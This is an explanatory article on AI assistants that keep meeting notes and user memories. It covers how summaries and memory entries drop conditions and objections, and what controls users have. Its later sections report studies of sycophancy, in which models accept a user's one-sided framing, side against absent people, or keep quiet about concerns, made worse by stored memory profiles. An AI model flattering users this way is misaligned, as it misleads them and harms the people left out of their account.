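# AI assistants as keepers of personal and institutional memory

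## What an assistant does when it keeps a record

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to predict what text comes next. Many assistants now also keep records. They write up meetings, store facts about their users, draft reports, and answer questions months later about what happened. One familiar kind is the AI notetaker, which ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) defines as software or a device that records, transcribes and summarises conversations. In a survey covered by Fortune's *Gen Zers are using AI to skip meetings, get promoted faster* (2025), 19% of full-time workers used AI tools to generate meeting notes automatically.

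Secretaries and clerks kept records long before computers. Now one piece of software can listen to a meeting, choose what to write down, file the record and answer questions from it, sometimes without anyone having read it.

### From an event to an answer

In an invented example, six people at a small software company meet in September to discuss a new product. Twenty minutes in, a manager says, "We could aim for March if legal clears it." Nobody objects, and the talk moves on to pricing. The event includes all of this, as well as the company lawyer's shrug and the private message she typed to a colleague at the time.

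When a notetaking tool joins a call, it records the audio, which no one has yet interpreted. The recording preserves a manager's hesitant tone but not a shrug or a private message. Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2025) note that people use side channels such as private messages during meetings to resolve issues and ask for clarification. Their paper, *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, evaluates a meeting-recap system with seven Microsoft employees.

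Speech-recognition software then produces a transcript, usually with speakers' names and times. Accuracy drops with accents, crosstalk and industry jargon, according to Microsoft's *AI note taking*, a guide for small businesses. In the example, the transcript has the manager's sentence word for word, beside her name.

Next a language model condenses the transcript into notes. The notes are an account, meaning any statement of what happened. One line reads, "The team agreed to launch in March." This line presents a possibility as a decision, leaves out the condition about legal, and attributes one person's suggestion to the whole team.

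The assistant shortens the meeting notes to one line, "Launch date: March," and stores it for later use. This line is a memory entry, like those that chat assistants with a memory feature keep about their users. In January, a colleague who joined the company after the meeting asks what launch date the team decided on, and the assistant answers "March."

The memory entry matches the notes, and the January answer matches the memory entry. Researchers call a claim grounded when its source supports it. The January answer is grounded in the memory entry but not in the transcript, so someone who checks it only against the memory entry will find nothing wrong.

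Working systems already join these stages. *AutoMeet* (2025), a proof-of-concept study in automotive engineering, combined AI-written minutes with a central documentation platform that staff could query through a chatbot. Microsoft lists five steps that most commercial notetakers follow: capture, transcribe, structure, summarise and sync. Syncing copies the notes into calendars, task lists and shared storage. A launch date can therefore end up as a calendar entry in March without the sentence it appeared in.

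### How the software condenses and finds text

Whether a summary keeps the manager's "if" depends partly on how it is made. Extractive summarisation copies sentences from the transcript unchanged, so a summary that included hers would have kept both "could" and "if legal clears it". Abstractive summarisation writes new, shorter sentences, and can lose conditions because they often depend on a few small words.

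The system that Asthana and colleagues built used both methods to make its list of highlights. One model went through the transcript utterance by utterance and marked key points and action items. It took in 106 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, enough for the utterance and some of the talk around it. Another model then wrote a short summary of each marked utterance with its surroundings. The researchers defined an utterance as a stretch of speech without a pause. If the manager had paused before "if legal clears it", the condition would have become a separate utterance, and the summary model would have received it only as part of the surrounding talk. If the lawyer had raised it half an hour later, it would not have been in the surrounding talk either.

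Recent models can take in a whole meeting at once. Their limit is the context window, which is all the text a model can draw on while it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives its size as up to a million tokens, depending on the model. An hour of talk is roughly ten thousand words and fits easily. However, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the amount of text grows, an effect known as context rot. For conversations that approach the limit, the company offers a service that automatically summarises the earlier parts, and the model continues from the summary.

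A new conversation in January starts with none of September's text in the window. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*, a lesson for users, explains that a model's answer can come from its training, from what someone puts into the conversation, or from what it looks up. Training cannot supply the launch date of a small company's unreleased product, so software has to search the stored text and place what it finds in the window, a step engineers call retrieval. If the search for "launch date" brings back the memory entry, the model answers from that line and the answer is wrong. If the search brought back the transcript instead, the model would have the condition to use.

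### Custody

The Society of American Archivists' dictionary defines custody as care and control, especially for security and preservation. InterPARES Trust's *custody* entry bases it on physical possession, which need not imply legal title. For AI assistants, the term must also cover the power to capture, select, store, retrieve, and correct or delete records.

Selection is the unusual item on that list because the software does it before any person has looked. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a theoretical paper about voice-driven AI in knowledge work, uses the doctor's note as its example and argues that the machine "pre-formats what enters the institutional record" and the physician ratifies the result afterwards. The physician can strike out a wrong sentence quite easily, but will find it harder to notice one that was left out.

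Several parties share custody of the record of the September meeting. An employee switched on the notetaker, the model's summary included the line about March, the vendor's servers hold the audio, and an administrator may control how long it stays there. The people involved often don't know about these arrangements. ABC News reported a list of professionals' worries, and the first was uncertainty about where the data is stored and for how long.

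Archival theory sets a stricter standard for a trustworthy keeper. In the *InterPARES 3 International Alliance Final Report*, which sums up a project on digital archives, Duranti and Allen require a neutral third party who has no stake in the content, has no reason to alter it, and lets nobody else alter it. An assistant that answers questions from notes it wrote is hardly a third party to them.

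### Accurate, complete, authentic

A record is accurate if it matches the event, complete if it omits nothing material, and authentic if it hasn't been changed since it was made. A record can easily have one of these qualities and lack another, as four possible versions of the September notes show.

| What the notes contain in January | Accurate | Complete | Authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The team agreed to launch in March", untouched since the meeting | No | No | Yes |
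| "The manager named March as a possible launch date", untouched | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The manager said the team could aim for May if legal clears it", untouched | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The manager said the team could aim for March if legal clears it", after someone silently rewrote the original line | Yes | Yes | No |

The silent rewrite made the notes more accurate but damaged them as evidence, because nobody reading them in January could tell what the team had been relying on since September. A dated correction beside the original line would have avoided the problem.

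Archivists have mostly focused on authenticity. Gilliland-Swetland (2002) notes in a footnote to *Testing Our Truths* that an authentic record was not necessarily accurate or complete when the archive received it. Under the international records standard ISO 15489, as summarised by the Digital Curation Centre, records should have authenticity, reliability, usability and integrity. Reliability is the closest of these to accuracy. Duranti and Allen define it as a record's trustworthiness as a statement of fact, and they would establish it from how complete the record's form is and how much control there was over its creation. The reliability of AI notes therefore depends largely on how closely anyone controlled the summarising.

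Psychologists who study witnesses measure two of these qualities as percentages. In *Eyewitness Recall and Testimony*, Pansky, Koriat and Goldsmith imagine a crime scene made up of 20 items. A witness recalls 10 of them and adds two that were never there. Her score for quantity is 50%, because she reported 10 of the 20 items, and her score for accuracy is 83%, because 10 of her 12 statements are right. The same fractions work for meeting notes. Notes with very few claims can score high on accuracy while leaving out most of the meeting. Vague wording can also raise accuracy, since "in the spring" is less likely to be wrong than "March".

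### Memory as reconstruction

The people in the room also remember the meeting, but imperfectly. Pansky and colleagues trace the modern view of memory to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 described remembering as an "effort after meaning". On this view, people reconstruct an event from what they retained, what they know and what they expect. Their expectations shape both what they take in and what they later recall. In an experiment by Brewer and Treyens, people who had briefly visited an office recalled objects that are common in offices but were absent from that one. Similarly, someone who expects planning meetings to end with a date could remember one that was never set.

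A confident, vivid memory can still be wrong. People often have detailed memories of how they heard about a disaster such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, but researchers have found many inconsistencies between those memories and what the same people first reported. People also remember fewer details, and remember them less accurately, when their attention was divided during an event, as it is for someone taking minutes by hand.

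### The argument for concern

The central worry about assistants as record keepers has four premises.

1. People treat the assistant's account as the record of what happened.
2. Such accounts contain omissions and errors.
3. Reading a wrong account changes what people remember.
4. The original is missing, or nobody reads it.

The conclusion is that errors become hard to correct. The second premise alone would be unremarkable, since every kind of record contains mistakes. Ordinarily a mistake comes to light because a reader doubts the notes, someone who was there remembers otherwise, or someone checks the original. The argument is that all of these safeguards can weaken together. Its obvious weak point is that one colleague who plays thirty seconds of audio in January can settle the question, whatever everyone else remembers.

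Surveys don't clearly show how far people defer to AI output. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reported that 35% of more than 1,000 employed US adults rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 86% of AI users said they treat it as a starting point, not a final answer. Both results can be true, since a person can regard a text as a draft and still never check it. Companies that sell AI products ran both surveys, which relied on self-reports and asked about AI output in general. Microsoft's guide to notetaking promises "a record that outlives the meeting" but also advises readers to treat the output as a first draft.

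Fortune reported that 41% of workers who skip meetings and rely on AI notes said the software had missed important context. That figure covers only the omissions people found out about, since someone who skipped a meeting and was never corrected would have had no reason to report one.

The claim about memory rests on the misinformation effect, the finding that wrong information encountered after an event makes people's reports of it less accurate. Related research concerns forgetting. *Let it go* describes experiments in which people studied words while writing them down. When the experimenters promised access to the written list and then withheld it, people remembered fewer words than those who had expected no help. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports a similar trade-off in a pattern-copying task, where relying on external information made people faster but worsened their memory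 of the material, though the results were more mixed when people knew a memory test was coming. Forgetting a condition is different from falsely remembering a decision, but a colleague who has forgotten the words "if legal clears it" won't know to object when the notes omit them.

A company may keep the original and still get little use from it. Asthana and colleagues cite research by Whittaker and others that found people were distracted by audio and video of meetings and preferred to skim transcripts. Those who skimmed missed the larger picture and were overconfident about what they recalled. Sometimes there is no other source to consult. The International Council on Archives warned in *Records in Business Systems* (2019) that information from business software increasingly serves as the only evidence of a process, although nobody designed the software for that purpose.

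The six colleagues might have fared no better without an assistant. One of them might have written "March, legal?" on a pad, or nothing at all. Asthana and colleagues describe traditional notetaking as often informal and a burden on the people who do it, and a participant asked in January would be reconstructing a conversation from four months earlier. To be fair, an assistant's record should therefore be compared with human notes and unaided recall of the same meeting, both on the number of mistakes and on how easily someone can find and correct them.

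## How chat assistants store what they know about a person

Chat assistants store short notes about the people who use them, such as a diet, a job or a fear of flying. OpenAI's ChatGPT has had three versions of this feature since 2024, and its competitors offer their own. These features differ mainly in when the software saves something and how much of what it saves the user can read.

### Saved memories

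OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and launched it that April. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

While replying to a user's message, the model can call a separate program to save a fact about the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this program as the "bio" tool, which adds, updates and deletes memory entries. The model sends it a short sentence, such as "User has a toddler who loves jellyfish," and the tool stores the sentence separately from the chat. In a later conversation, the sentence can go into the context window along with the new message, so the user doesn't have to repeat it.

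Users could ask ChatGPT to remember a detail, or the model could save one unprompted. They could view the saved entries in their settings, delete some or all of them, or switch the feature off. Deleting a chat did not delete the entries saved from it. In September 2024, after feedback from early users, OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice that appeared in the chat and linked to the list of entries.

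OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of its newest system, says that saved memories worked rather like a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The saved memories also went out of date.

### Past chats and background rewriting

In April 2025 ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved list. Paying users got this first, and in June free users got a version that covered only recent conversations. OpenAI now describes the April release as the first version of "dreaming", its name for background rewriting, in which an assistant rereads past material between conversations and revises its stored memory. The saved list and dreaming ran side by side for the next year because dreaming did not work well enough alone.

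The third version, released in June 2026, uses a background process called dreaming, which combines information from many conversations into one body of stored text, including details the user mentioned only in passing. No single message has to prompt it to save something. The process also revises the text as time passes, for instance by changing a planned trip to a past one. OpenAI began with paying users in the United States and planned to add free users within weeks, having cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of its previous level.

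The user sees a summary of the stored text on a page that covers their work, hobbies and travel. They can type a correction, highlight a passage and correct it, or tell ChatGPT to stop bringing a subject up. Some users can also switch back to the old list.

When the user asks something new, the software searches stored material if doing so is likely to improve the reply. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the plan and region. In one of the company's demonstrations, a user asks for help with a work trip to Singapore. The reply plans the free days around wildlife photography and air conditioning, and avoids restaurants with cramped seating for solo diners, though the request mentioned none of these. Memory can also affect the wording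 of a web search, so a mistaken entry about where someone lives could change which restaurants the search finds.

OpenAI tested all three versions on whether ChatGPT's replies used facts from earlier chats, followed the user's preferences and allowed for the passage of time. It reports gains on each. The tests measure how well ChatGPT uses facts the testers were looking for, but not how many wrong or unwanted statements the process might store alongside them.

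### Searching old chats and writing a profile

An assistant can search old conversations when a question comes up, or it can use them to write a profile of the user in advance and start new conversations from that profile.

A search of past chats can return the user's own sentence, including any "might" or "if", whereas a profile can leave out the condition, as the line about March did. Search can still miss the right chat or return a joke as a fact, but it keeps the original wording for someone to read.

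Anthropic's assistant, Claude, offers chat search and memory as separate features, according to *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Paying users can ask what they discussed about a subject. The search appears as a step in the conversation, and the answer links to the original chats. For the memory feature, Claude writes short files during a conversation, each on one topic, either on its own or because the user asked.

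An earlier version of Claude's memory, which a few organisations still have, summarised a user's chats and rewrote the combined summary every 24 hours. Simon Willison, a blogger who had been comparing Claude's search with ChatGPT's memory, remarked in September 2025 that this summary looked much more like OpenAI's approach. By August 2026 Anthropic had moved most users to the topic files. It had therefore gone from a profile rewritten in the background to entries written during a chat, while OpenAI had made the opposite change.

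Anthropic's change from a daily summary to topic files made the memory easier to read and correct, but it also let the memory outlast the conversations it came from. Anthropic said that under the daily summary, deleting a conversation removed its contents from the memory within a day. Topic files remain after the conversation is deleted, so a user who deletes a chat but keeps the file can no longer check the file against what she said.

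### Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI

Google's Gemini is closer to ChatGPT. It refers to a user's past chats and generates "personalised insights" from them, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (updated October 2026). In November, Google began releasing a page called Memory summary. According to Keverenge (2026) in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, the page sorts details under headings such as relationships, work and interests, lets the user edit them, and keeps a history of changes. Google officially limits the page to adult subscribers in the United States, although Keverenge also opened it with a free account abroad.

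Microsoft's Copilot keeps a list of saved memories, merges related ones and updates those that are out of date. Microsoft states on one help page that Copilot asks before saving something important, but on another, dated February 2026, that the workplace version saves key information automatically. The workplace version also makes inferences from old chats, a feature Microsoft scheduled for general release between mid-September and late October 2026.

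The consumer version of Copilot also exchanges information with other Microsoft products. A chat about holidays can change what a user sees on Bing and MSN, and browsing there can change Copilot's replies. Microsoft says people without a Microsoft 365 subscription may see advertisements based on their saved memories unless they turn this off. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements.

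Meta AI started storing details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger in late 2024, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025). It saves a detail when the user asks or when the software detects something relevant, and Meta promises a "Memory updated" notice each time, which opens the list of saved details. According to Gangwar's *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (2026), the company would also personalise AI replies with data that other businesses share with it. Users can refuse the personalisation, but Meta still collects the data.

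Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent, an assistant that carries out tasks and makes suggestions unasked. In October 2026 the company added "active memory", which El Khyat (2026), in *Meta's new AI wants to remember everything you tell it*, describes as keeping useful information from earlier conversations. Memory may soon also draw on speech that wasn't addressed to an assistant. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta looks to reassure AI users it can be trusted*, wrote that Meta was using cute characters and fun devices to encourage people to adopt an always-on AI recorder.

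The companies also treat sensitive subjects differently. Claude stores nothing about health, religion, politics or similar matters unless the user turns on a separate setting, and it never stores criminal history or immigration status. Meta AI may need an explicit request before it remembers certain topics. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise replies. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from storing sensitive details, such as health information, unless a user asked. It now cautions on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

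### What 2,050 memory entries contained

Dash and colleagues, led from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, examined what ChatGPT had actually stored about its users. Eighty regular users obtained copies of their ChatGPT data under European data-protection law and donated them for research. Most lived in Europe or the United States, and nearly three quarters were men. The researchers searched the files for the confirmation that the bio tool leaves after saving an entry, then traced each one to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people. All came from the older saved-memory system, so the results don't describe the profile that dreaming writes.

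To find out who had asked for each entry, the researchers searched the triggering messages for words and phrases such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". They found a request behind 84 entries, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had started the other 96% itself. Such a search would miss "from now on, call me Sam" and wrongly count "how can I save money?" It may also have missed some requests because the trigger words listed in the paper are English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages. But even if it missed four out of every five requests, about 80% of the entries would still have been made without one. This fits poorly with OpenAI's later description of saved memories as dependent on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip.

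**Personal data.** The team gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the legal definitions of personal data and had it label the entries. It classified 28% of them as personal data. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand to check the method. They agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time, so the 28% is a rough figure. The legal definition is also very broad. It covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, and a strict reader might apply it to nearly every entry.

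More worryingly, the model placed 7% of the 2,050 entries, or about 140, in the law's special categories, which include health, ethnicity and religion. Only 84 of all the entries followed a detected request. If the labels are roughly right, dozens of sensitive entries followed no detected request, despite OpenAI's stated policy.

**Psychological content.** GPT-4o also checked each entry for seven kinds of mental state, including emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs. It found at least one in 52% of entries, and agreed with the human labellers 93% of the time on this task. The categories are broad, so the 52% covers everyday tastes as well as private fears. One entry recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. Another, which the researchers used to illustrate non-literal language, noted that a user had compared their hair to a basket of bananas. Desires, which include ordinary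 preferences, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries.

The paper's abstract states that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. The methods section, however, defines this figure as the share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's text, averaged over all entries. Because this measures shared vocabulary, an entry can score well while changing the user's meaning. If the manager in the invented meeting had typed her sentence to ChatGPT, the entry "could aim for March" would score 100% because she used every word in it, even though it omits her condition about legal.

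The score also depends on what counts as the user's text. The average overlap was 47% when each entry was compared only with the message that triggered it. Adding the user's earlier messages in the same conversation raised it to 63%, and adding earlier memories from that conversation raised it to 70%. The 84% also includes memories from all the user's past conversations. An entry that repeated a mistake from an earlier memory would therefore score as a match, just as the January answer about the launch date matched the memory entry but not the meeting.

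A second test came closer to measuring whether the entries were true. GPT-4o rated how well each entry followed from the full history. It rated 77% as stating or paraphrasing something in the history, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. One user had written "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend. Some ratings were too low because the entries came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not receive. On a sample of 50 entries, the researchers agreed with about 94% of GPT-4o's ratings.

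Most of the entries were probably faithful to what people had typed, but about one in eleven had little or no visible support. The rating also could not measure what the faithful entries had left out.

The study offers only a hint about systems that store more of what people type. The researchers got openly available models to imitate how ChatGPT writes memories, then tested them on about 13,600 messages, most of which had triggered no entry. The share of entries with sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. Some of the rise may be due to filtering, since the researchers had first dropped messages that contained no sensitive data, unless those messages had triggered an entry. Dreaming may also select its material quite differently.

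### How much users control

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all promise users control over these features, and Anthropic makes the same promise in the title *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The claim is most accurate for switching memory off, which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all allow. All four also offer some kind of temporary chat that adds nothing to memory.

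Users have much less say over what the software writes while memory is on. They influence it through what they type, but few people compose a message with the memory entry in mind. Dash and colleagues built a tool, Attribution Shield, to help users reword messages so that they reveal less. It would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated nearly all the rewordings less revealing. However, the tool puts the work on the user, and it prevents the assistant from learning things the user might want it to know.

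People can only correct the entries they can see. Claude's list is the most open of these designs, since Anthropic says it shows everything in memory and lets the user edit each file. ChatGPT's summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources it does not display individually. Even if a user finds no errors in the summary, the rest of the stored material could still contain some. ChatGPT can also list sources under a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor behind the answer. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, an older help page, says that Gemini sometimes displays its "Your saved info" label by mistake.

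Removing a fact usually takes several steps, because the same fact can sit in a stored entry and in the chats it came from.

| Assistant | Where the user can look | What it takes to remove a fact |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary page, or a list in the older version | Delete it from the summary or list, and from every chat, file and connected app that contains it |
| Claude | A list of topic files | Delete it from the topic file, and delete the chat so that a search can't find it |
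| Gemini | A summary page with a history of changes, for eligible users | Delete it from the summary, and delete all chats that contain it |
| Copilot at work | A list of saved memories | Delete the saved memory, and switch off personalisation from chat history |
| Meta AI | A list of saved details | Delete the detail, which may still come up if the user mentioned it recently |

Several controls also do less than their names suggest. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes a subject come up less often but does not delete the source. Turning off saved memories in Copilot does not delete the existing ones. If a workplace user turns off Copilot's use of chat history to erase its inferences, turning it back on within 30 days restores them.

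An employer can limit an employee's control further. According to Anthropic's help page in November 2026, when an organisation turns off Claude's memory, existing entries remain, but employees can't read or delete them until someone turns memory back on. The August version of the page stated that entries would be deleted immediately.

Only the account holder has these controls, but the entries often concern other people. Claude's memory can cover the people in a user's work and life. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) relays a WIRED report that Muse's internal instructions call for a page on each of a user's contacts, with hourly updates on the relationship, the person's history and ways to strengthen the connection. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta's new motto* that Meta has made privacy central to Muse, but those contacts have no settings menu in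 which to read their pages.

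## What summaries and memories leave out

Summaries and memory entries can mislead as badly by omission as by mistake. In selective recall, every sentence is true, but the choice of what to include gives a false picture.

Suppose the six colleagues from the invented September meeting meet again in October and decide to switch to a cheaper payment supplier. Before they decide, an engineer objects that the move will take two people off security work for a month, and the lawyer objects that the contract has no exit clause. Nobody answers either of them. The notes could record this in two ways:

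- "The team decided to switch to the cheaper supplier."
- "The team decided to switch to the cheaper supplier. An engineer warned that the move would take two people off security work for a month, and the lawyer warned that the contract has no exit clause. The team resolved neither point."

Both versions are accurate. On the measures psychologists use for witnesses, the short version scores 100% for accuracy but 33% for quantity, because it includes one of the three items. If the supplier later doubles its prices, a director who reads the short version could reasonably conclude that the lawyer never noticed the missing clause.

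False statements are easier to catch than omissions because a reader can look them up. Anyone who doubts "The team agreed to launch in March" can search the transcript for "March". Nothing in the short October notes would lead a reader to the exit clause, so she would have to read the whole transcript or already know about the objection. Software that links each line of the notes to the transcript wouldn't help her, because the notes have no line about the clause.

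Errors of omission are also harder to define. Every summary leaves out most of a meeting, and some of what it leaves out, such as small talk, doesn't matter. Before anyone can count these errors, they have to decide what the notes should have contained.

### Counting what meeting summaries miss

In *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026) assessed AI summaries of 114 meetings: 34 city council meetings, 22 private company meetings and 58 White House press briefings. Three OpenAI models from 2025 summarised each transcript. The researchers work at Cisco, whose Webex software writes meeting summaries.

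To decide what the summaries should contain, the researchers had two AI models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each draft a list of the points and decisions in a transcript. Their software compared the drafts, reviewed the items that didn't match, and merged the results into a reference list of about 26 items per meeting. People checked the lists only for the 22 private meetings. The same two models then judged how well each summary matched the list.

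| Model | Reference items covered | Items missed per meeting | Claims made per meeting | Claims judged inaccurate per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80% | 5.3 | 28 | 12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 3.2 | 37 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 1.2 | 40 | 18 |

The paper reports missing content as the dominant failure of coverage, with 2,200 cases. That is close to true by definition, because "missing" was the only label the judges had for an item a summary didn't cover. The total also adds both judges' counts, so each judge found about 1,100. The coverage rates are more informative, and they differed considerably between models. GPT-5.1 left out the least, but it also wrote the most and had the most claims marked inaccurate.

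These rates probably understate the problem in the October example. A summary gets credit for an item if it includes the main point. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a committee approved an extension through June 2026. A summary that mentions the extension but not the date still covers the item, although it loses marks on a separate measure of detail. All items also count equally, so a summary that included 24 of 26 items and dropped both objections would score 92%.

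The reference lists could also have gaps. If both drafting models overlooked an objection, a summary could leave it out without penalty. People had checked the private meetings' lists for missing decisions, and coverage there was similar, between 84% and 96%, which is mildly reassuring.

The judges labelled another 5,619 claims in the summaries "unsupported", but they compared each claim with the reference list and not with the transcript, so a true detail that the list omitted would also count as unsupported. More than three quarters of these labels came from the White House briefings, where the summaries were much more detailed than the lists. For one briefing in January 2024, the judges found about 48 claims in a summary and marked about 31 of them unsupported, but they found no direct contradictions. The researchers suspect that the list was not detailed enough. Only the transcripts could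 show whether the unsupported claims were false, and some may be true details that the models left out when they drafted the lists.

### Whether omissions fall evenly

Averages can also hide whether some people's information goes missing more often than others'. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this with records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Social workers had written a short description of each person's needs. Rickman used Llama 3, a model from Meta, to make a second version of each description with only the gender changed. "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man". Any consistent difference between a model's summaries of the two versions must then come from the model.

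Four openly available models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were from 2024. BART and T5, both from 2019, served as a comparison.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women, but Gemma's did. When the person was a man, Gemma used about 5% more words for physical health problems and about 8% more for mental health problems. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men, and "complex" 167 times about men and 105 times about women. BART and T5 also showed some differences, but less consistently.

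The paired examples are more striking than the averages. In one Gemma summary, a man went to hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The summary for a woman with the same record mentioned a fall and "subsequent health complications". Another man had "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck", while the summary for a woman with the same record mentioned only her current situation and healthcare needs. A care manager who read the women's summaries would see less reason to hurry, even though nothing in them is false.

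Rickman also checked whether the models had invented illnesses for the men. A search for 54 medical terms across all the summaries found only 18 cases in which a summary included a diagnosis that was absent from the original. The gap therefore arose mainly because the models left things out of the women's summaries.

The descriptions in the study were no longer than 500 words, the models are small and more than two years old, and Rickman did not measure whether anyone received less care. Still, the contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma shows that two models of similar size and age can differ on this, so a buyer can't assume either result without testing.

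### Hearing one side

A personal assistant usually has only its user's account of events, whereas a meeting notetaker records everyone on the call. If the manager tells her assistant in November that the lawyer keeps blocking her projects, it may store "User's colleague blocks her projects." The entry matches what she typed, but it lacks the lawyer's reasons because the assistant never received them, not because the software dropped them when selecting what to store.

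An assistant could allow for this by asking what the lawyer would say, but often it doesn't. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of eight language models on requests for advice, found that they accepted the user's framing in 90% of responses. Researchers call excessive agreement with a user, or praise for them, sycophancy. To detect it in a quarrel without knowing who was right, one can present the same conflict to a model twice, once from each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that a model which sides with both people must be making inconsistent judgements.

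The problem also occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated classifier on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. Another Claude model did the classifying, so the exact rates are uncertain.

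One-sided answers can affect how people see a conflict. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better. An exploratory analysis found that the sycophantic version mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view, which suggests a cause without establishing one. The study did not test whether people remembered the conflict differently.

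### Whether memory makes answers more agreeable

A stored memory could make this worse because it carries the user's version into later conversations. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that it often does, although the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chats from 38 American students. They condensed each student's chats into a memory profile and gave it to five models along with ten requests for advice. All ten came from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't at least hint that the writer was in the wrong. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time. The profiles raised its rate by about 45 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4's by 33 and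 GPT-4.1 Mini's by 16. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change.

For the three models that changed, the full chats had an effect of between 2 and 12 points, much smaller than that of the profiles. But the profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues think the instruction may have mattered more than the information, so the condensing may not explain the difference.

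Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, looked more directly at what condensing removes. They generated conversations in which a user states a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals and an assistant replies. Three commercial memory services, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, extracted and stored information from these conversations. A model then answered a question on the same subject. The researchers counted how often it gave the user's wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without any context.

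| What GPT-5.2 received | Switched on moral questions | Switched on science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The main cause appears to be that the services often kept the user's claim and dropped the assistant's correction. Suppose a user argues that it's fine to read a partner's messages, and the assistant explains why it isn't. The entry "User thinks reading a partner's messages is fine" is true, but it leaves out the assistant's reply. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was about the same whether the assistant had argued against the user or supported them. It fell to 7% when the user had admitted the mistake, since the admission was something the user said.

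The design is therefore partly at fault. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's entries with short summaries that kept both speakers' contributions, the rate on moral questions fell from 41% to 13%. The summaries were about as short as the memories, so the improvement didn't come from extra length. Mem0's entries also helped when the user had been right, correcting most of the model's wrong answers on moral questions.

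The largest comparison found a smaller average effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on about 3,300 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. They counted silence about a relevant concern as a form of sycophancy. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, which suggests that the match between the user and the message matters. The users were invented, so the figures don't show how often this happens in practice.

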